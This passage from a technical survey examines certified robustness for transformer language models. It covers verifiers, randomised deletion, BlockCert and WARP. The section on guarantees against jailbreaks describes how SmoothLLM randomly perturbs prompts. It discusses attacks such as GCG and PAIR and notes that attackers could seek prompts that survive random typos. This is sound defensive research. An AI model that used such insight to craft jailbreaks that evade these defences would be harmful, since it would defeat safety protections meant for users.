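Sampling avoids the problem of ties, because probabilities change gradually where a greedy choice would flip. At temperature 1, Emadi's identity for softmax limits the change in the probability of any set of next tokens to L‖δ‖/2. These differences add up over T steps, so the probability of any property of the whole answer changes by at most

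T L‖δ‖ / 2.

With L = 10 and 500 tokens, keeping every such probability within one percentage point requires ‖δ‖ ≤ 4 × 10^−6. The limit is strict, but it applies directly to properties such as "the answer contains working exploit code".

### What an unchanged output establishes

A certificate proves that a model's output is stable, not that it is correct or safe. If a model answers a dangerous request in full, a certificate with a large radius proves that it also does so for all nearby inputs. If the model refuses, the certificate proves that it also refuses every input within the radius, but it does not cover the same request reworded, translated or followed by an adversarial suffix of 20 tokens.

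Some changes to the input should change the answer. If a ball around "increase the dose" also contains "decrease the dose", a certificate for that ball proves that the model gives the same answer to both. A larger radius is therefore not always better for text. A useful set of changes would contain only those that preserve the meaning, and none of the distances above defines such a set.

### Computing output ranges for one region

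A Lipschitz bound uses one slope for a whole domain, while a verifier examines only the region around one input. Brau and colleagues define a verifier as a program that takes a model, an input and a radius, and either proves that the prediction is stable within that radius or returns "unknown". Running the verifier with larger and smaller radii finds the largest radius for which it can prove stability.

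Softmax and layer normalisation contain exponentials and divisions, so exact solvers for linear arithmetic cannot encode them, as *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) explains. Most verifiers for transformers therefore use linear relaxation. They enclose each nonlinear operation between two linear functions that are valid over the range of its inputs, and combine these functions through the layers. The result is a linear lower bound a · x + b on the winner's lead. Within distance r of the input x₀, this bound is never below

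a · x₀ + b − r‖a‖,

and if that number is positive, the prediction is certified. The method can fail to prove a true claim but never proves a false one, provided each enclosing function is valid.

Attention scores require products of queries and keys. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, set out the planes that enclose such a product. Suppose a query entry is q = 2 + t and a key entry is k = 3 − t, where t lies between −1 and 1. Then q lies between 1 and 3 and k between 2 and 4. Two planes lie above the product qk over these ranges:

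- 4q + k − 4, which equals 7 + 3t here
- 2q + 3k − 6, which equals 7 − t here

The plane 2q + k − 2, which equals 5 + t, lies below it. The resulting ranges are:

| Method | Range of qk |
|---|---|
| Multiplying the two ranges | 2 to 12 |
| First upper plane | 4 to 10 |
| Second upper plane | 4 to 8 |
| Best blend of the two | 4 to 7 |
| True range | 4 to 6.25 |

The planes do better than the plain ranges because they account for q rising when k falls. Earlier verifiers always used the first upper plane. The smaller of the two planes would be tighter everywhere, but it isn't linear. Liu, Zhang and Zhao write it with a ReLU, as min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b), and then apply the known linear bounds for ReLU. Because ReLU(z) ≥ αz for every α between 0 and 1, each α gives a valid blend of the planes, and an optimiser can search for the best one. Here the best blend is one quarter of the first plane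 and three quarters of the second. In 1,400 tests on ten sentiment classifiers, the largest of which was a compressed BERT called TinyBERT, the method gave more precise results than the older planes on most tasks but took longer.

Bounds on softmax lose precision in a similar way. Suppose three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3, and each attention score can be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5. Each weight is then between 0.155 and 0.576. If a verifier allows all three weights to be 0.576 at once, its upper bound on the weighted average is 3.46, although no average of 1, 2 and 3 can exceed 3. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 lowers the bound to 2.42. The true maximum is 2.36, which occurs when the third score is 0.5 and the others are −0.5.

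In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) prove that this maximum always occurs at a corner of the box of allowed scores. After sorting the values, a program needs to check only a number of corners proportional to the length of the text. They also prove that no method can get a tighter bound from the score ranges alone; that would require knowing how the scores depend on one another or on the values. Their tests used small attention models for images, not text.

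### Radii for small text classifiers

The best-documented radii for text come from *GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which compares its verifier with CROWN-BaF, a 2020 verifier by Shi and colleagues. CROWN-BaF splits softmax into exponentials, a reciprocal and a product and bounds each separately, whereas GaLileo bounds softmax in one step. Extending the usual case distinctions to all n scores would create up to 3^n cases, but GaLileo needs only 2n because it treats each score separately.

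The models were classifiers with 3, 6 or 12 layers, widths from 128 to 512, and four attention heads. The largest had only about 14 million weights outside its embeddings. Like CenterNorm, their normalisation omits division by the standard deviation, the step whose slope can reach 316 in an ordinary transformer. Earlier verifiers also omitted this step to improve their results.

For each setting, Zhang, Shen and colleagues took ten correctly classified sentences of fewer than 32 words and changed the embedding of one word at a time. These are the average certified Euclidean radii at width 128, for film reviews (SST) and business reviews (Yelp):

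| Data | Layers | CROWN-BaF | GaLileo | GaLileo, seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 3 | 0.328 | 0.337 | 6 |
| SST | 6 | 0.083 | 0.111 | 16 |
| SST | 12 | 0.0037 | 0.0047 | 53 |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.137 | 0.181 | 6 |
| Yelp | 6 | 0.0056 | 0.0081 | 22 |

In its abstract, *GaLileo* claims radii up to 3.24 times larger than CROWN-BaF's, but the largest ratio in its main results is 2.91, for a six-layer Yelp model under a different norm, and on SST the ratio never exceeds 1.38.

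A more serious problem with the comparison is that GaLileo's printed formula for the plane below softmax does not always give a lower bound. For example, suppose there are two tokens, the first with a score between 0 and 0.5 and the second with a score between −0.5 and 0. When both scores are 0, the plane and the first token's weight both equal 0.5. When the scores are 0.5 and −0.5, the plane reaches 0.745, but the weight is only 0.731. With ranges ten times as wide, the plane reaches 1.49, although no weight can exceed 1. The proof fails because it adds up the effects of the individual scores as if they did not interact. Unless the program uses a different formula from the paper, GaLileo's radii are estimates rather than certificates. CROWN-BaF uses other planes and is not affected.

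CROWN-BaF's radius on SST shrinks by a factor of 89 between 3 and 12 layers, or about 1.65 per layer, though part of this may reflect differences between the trained models. This is much slower than the growth in the product of Lipschitz bounds, which increased by a factor of 2.6 × 10^8 per layer in the unit-norm example. For a model without full normalisation, examining one region makes proofs possible at 12 layers, but the radius is below 0.01 and covers a single word.

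Certificates that cover changes to several words have smaller radii than those that cover one. GaLileo's average radius for a three-layer SST model was 0.149 when Zhang, Shen and colleagues changed the two most fragile words of a sentence together, and 0.047 when they changed the five most fragile.

DeepT, a different kind of verifier that Bonaert and colleagues published in 2021, seems to work better on deeper models. It tracks the set of reachable vectors as a zonotope, a shape built by adding line segments. Zhang, Shen and colleagues report DeepT radii of 0.194, 0.088 and 0.025 on Yelp for models of width 128 with 3, 6 and 12 layers. The six-layer radius is about 16 times CROWN-BaF's, if both tests used the same models and similar sentences. DeepT took 48 seconds to compute each radius at that depth.

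None of these radii is reported alongside a measured distance to the nearest synonym in the same model. A certified region protects only against synonyms that lie inside it, although Liu, Zhang and Zhao suggest that it can remove the worry about synonym attacks.

### Certificates inside GPT-2

Zhang, Huang and colleagues went beyond small classifiers to GPT-2 with its standard layer normalisation. Their main results are about the model's internal attention rather than its output. For example, they certify that an attention head keeps giving most weight to the same token when every coordinate of every embedding can change by up to ε.

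The method represents the reachable vectors by polynomials, so it expands a product such as (2 + t)(3 − t) to 6 + t − t² instead of enclosing it between planes. It also uses the facts that attention weights sum to 1 and that layer normalisation bounds every coordinate of a token, however far the input moves.

On 60 sentences with a repeated name, they tested two first-layer heads that earlier work had identified as detectors of repeated tokens. These are the shares of sentences certified:

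| Head | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 0% |

At ε = 0.002, both heads failed. On the 60 unchanged sentences, head 0.10 showed the expected attention every time, but head 0.1 did so on only 36. Zhang, Huang and colleagues therefore overstate when they say that inspecting single inputs cannot reveal the difference between the heads.

Only the first-layer results are proofs in the strict sense, although the paper describes all its results as sound. For several layers, the method approximates them by their Jacobian at the original input and adds a remainder for the error. The reported multi-layer results use a remainder estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2, which cannot guarantee that no worse point exists. A search over 450 combinations of input and radius found no counterexample. A proven remainder is available, but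 on a four-layer test model it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled one.

With this reservation, Zhang, Huang and colleagues believe that theirs is the first end-to-end verification of a model with 124 million parameters. For GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million, the method certified 41.1 per cent of cases, while a search for counterexamples found none in 90.9 per cent. Each sample took about 45 minutes. The regions in these experiments extend at most 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest token, so they contain no alternative text.

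In one experiment on BERT-tiny, a very small encoder, they built a region from five paraphrases of a sentence. One first-layer head kept its most-attended token in 43 to 57 per cent of cases, depending on the sentence, and another in 0 to 57 per cent. This region is more relevant than a small ball, but the result covers only first-layer attention.

### Random deletion and majority votes

Randomised smoothing gives certificates for edits to the text itself. It replaces the classifier with a program that makes many random changes to the input, runs the classifier on each version and returns the most common answer. For images, the random changes are usually Gaussian noise. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that Gaussian noise has no natural meaning for discrete tokens. Its method instead removes random parts of the prompt, and must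 leave the fixed chat template intact.

*RS-Del* (2023) introduced random deletion as a way to certify edit distance, and *CERT-ED* (2024) extended it to text classification with any number of classes. Each token disappears independently with probability p. Suppose an attacker replaces r tokens. With probability p^r, all r of them disappear, and the original and the altered text then leave exactly the same random remainder. The attack can therefore lower the winner's share of the vote, μ, by at most 1 − p^r. The winner keeps a majority if

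μ > 3/2 − p^r.

Replacements are the worst case, so the same condition covers any mixture of r insertions, deletions and replacements.

With p = 0.9, certifying one edit requires a vote share above 60 per cent, three require 77 per cent and six require 97 per cent. Even a unanimous vote cannot certify seven edits, because 0.9^7 is below one half. Raising p to 0.99 extends the limit to 68 edits, but the classifier then receives on average only two words of a 200-word text. A higher deletion rate therefore allows larger certificates but reduces accuracy. *AdaptDel* (2025) adapts the rate instead of fixing it in advance.

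Nobody can compute the exact vote share, since a 200-word text has 2^200 possible deletions, so a program samples random versions and calculates a lower confidence limit for the share. If 1,000 versions all give the same answer, the true share is above 99.3 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence, which certifies six edits at p = 0.9. If 100 versions all agree, the limit is 93.3 per cent, enough for five edits, and with ten it is too low for even one. A certificate therefore needs hundreds or thousands of runs and has a small chance of being wrong.

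The method treats the model as a black box, so normalisation, depth and size don't weaken the proof. But its certificate applies only to the voting system, not to the original model. The method also needs a fixed set of answers to vote on. Two sampled paragraphs are rarely identical, so free text must first be sorted into categories such as "refusal" and "compliance". *CluCERT* (2025) combines smoothing for large models with denoising and clustering.

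### Guarantees against jailbreaks

SmoothLLM defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It makes N copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and follows the majority of the responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) formally states that if a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model with probability α, the defence's probability of success is the probability that at least half of the N copies fail. For α = 0.7 and N = 10, this is 95 per cent.

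To calculate α, the theorem assumes without proof that the adversarial suffix stops working whenever at least k of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested this assumption on GCG, which searches for suffixes with gradients, and PAIR, which rewrites prompts in ordinary language. Success rates fell exponentially as more characters changed, rather than dropping suddenly to zero. The paper therefore assumes only that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes.

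The difference can be large. If 70 per cent of copies receive k or more changes and ε = 0.2, then α is only guaranteed to be at least 0.56, and the guarantee for ten copies falls from 95 to 76 per cent. The value of ε also comes from known attacks, and an attacker who searches for prompts that survive random typing errors could make it much larger.

### BlockCert

Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, uses Lipschitz bounds to limit the effect of changing a model rather than its input. Suppose each block of a model is replaced by a copy whose output differs from the original's by at most εᵢ on every input, and both versions have the Lipschitz bound Lᵢ. At each step, the new block multiplies the existing error by at most Lᵢ and adds at most εᵢ. For L blocks numbered from 0, the final error is therefore at most

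Σᵢ εᵢ × (product of the bounds Lⱼ of all later blocks).

Andric proved this theorem in Lean 4, a program that checks every step of a proof. The theorem assumes both conditions, and Andric does not prove them for a real language model. In the experiments, εᵢ is the largest error on a few traced prompts. The main test of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, used 251 tokens in all. Agreement was close, but the copies had the same weights as the original blocks, so the errors came only from numerical differences.

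Andric certified local Lipschitz bounds of between 1,100 and 1,900, in a ball of radius 1, for five of TinyLlama's 22 feed-forward parts. Multiplying these by attention bounds gave 160,000 to 600,000 for a whole block. The attention bounds come from spectral norms, so the block figures are not proven without a further limit on token size. The block figures also leave out the 1 that the residual connection adds to the feed-forward bound, which makes them less than 0.1 per cent too low.

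Even if these figures held everywhere, they would give a very weak guarantee. With a bound of 200,000 for each of the 21 later blocks, an error of 0.002 in the first block could grow to about 10^108. The largest error Andric observed anywhere in the model was 2.13.

Andric also made a deliberate edit, reducing the feed-forward output of block 15 to a third of its size. This changed the block's output by up to 4.26 and the final hidden state by up to 42. The six remaining blocks thus magnified the change about tenfold, while a bound of 200,000 per block would allow a factor of 6 × 10^31. The edit raised correct refusals from none to three out of 12 harmful prompts, but no one could have predicted from a bound on the size of the change whether refusals would become more or less common.

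### WARP

*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) obtains radii that look large enough to be useful by certifying only the end of the network. It repairs a classifier that adversarial sentences have fooled. The method adjusts the dense layer just before the final classification layer until every chosen sentence has the right label with a margin of at least 1, while keeping the existing labels of a second set of sentences.

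The certificate covers only those last two layers. Its radius is margin/(2L), where L is the product of the two layers' spectral norms, and it applies to changes in the vector that enters them. The proof does not cover the encoder, including its attention and normalisation layers, so it does not limit how far changing a word can move that vector.

(Hsu and colleagues state that the margin itself has the Lipschitz bound L, but the correct bound is √2 L. The radius remains valid because it divides by 2 and not by √2.)

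Sentiment classification and textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, gave these results:

| Model | Task | Median certified radius | First label change found, in radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | sentiment | 0.211 | 25 |
| BERT | sentiment | 0.016 | 400 |
| DistilBERT | entailment | 0.305 | 25 |
| BERT | entailment | 0.028 | 250 |

Hsu and colleagues use the last column to measure how conservative the bound is. It probably exaggerates, because they looked for label changes with 1,000 random perturbations at each distance. In 768 dimensions, the best of 1,000 random directions has only about 12 per cent of its length along the steepest direction. If the margin changes roughly linearly, random search therefore overestimates the distance to the boundary by a factor of about 8.5. The unnecessary factor of √2 accounts for some more of the gap.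 After both corrections, the bound is perhaps two times too large for DistilBERT and 20 to 35 times too large for BERT.

Real attacks lie far outside the certified region. Among 1,207 adversarial sentences for the DistilBERT sentiment model, the median distance from the nearest repaired example was 37 times the certified radius, and only five sentences were within 20 times the radius. The repaired model still classified 69 per cent of all 1,207 correctly, but the certificates do not guarantee this.

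The repair also lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews from 98.2 to 91.4 per cent. When Hsu and colleagues dropped the requirement to preserve existing labels, the median radius rose fivefold to 1.06, but ordinary accuracy fell to 0.8 per cent. Judged by radii alone, this change would have looked like a large improvement.

### Comparing the routes

| Route | Largest model | Change covered | Strength of the guarantee | Cost |
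|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training under a small Lipschitz bound (Newhouse and colleagues) | 145 million parameters | Small changes to all embeddings | Proof | Constrained training, then one run per input |
| Linear relaxation (CROWN-BaF) | 12 layers, width 512 | Small change to one word's embedding | Proof, for a model without full normalisation | About 70 seconds per word |
| Polynomial sets (Zhang, Huang and colleagues) | GPT-2 medium, 355 million parameters | Changes to all embeddings, up to 7% of the nearest swap | Proof in the first layer, sampled error term beyond it | About 45 minutes per sample |
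| Random deletion (*CERT-ED*) | Any classifier that can be run many times | A few insertions, deletions or replacements | Holds with a chosen confidence, for the vote only | Hundreds or thousands of runs |
| SmoothLLM | Any chat model | Jailbreaks that depend on exact characters | Depends on an assumption about the attack | One run per copy of the prompt |
| BlockCert | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | Replacement of blocks | Proven theorem, unproven conditions | About 30 seconds to extract five blocks |
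| WARP | BERT | Change to the vector entering the last two layers | Proof for those layers | About a minute of repair |

Of these methods, only random deletion guarantees anything about inserted and deleted words without assuming how the attack works. However, it certifies a vote over copies of the text with many words deleted, rather than the original model's behaviour. Methods that analyse the network itself change the model less, but they certify only small regions. For GPT-2, these regions are smaller than the distance to the nearest different token.
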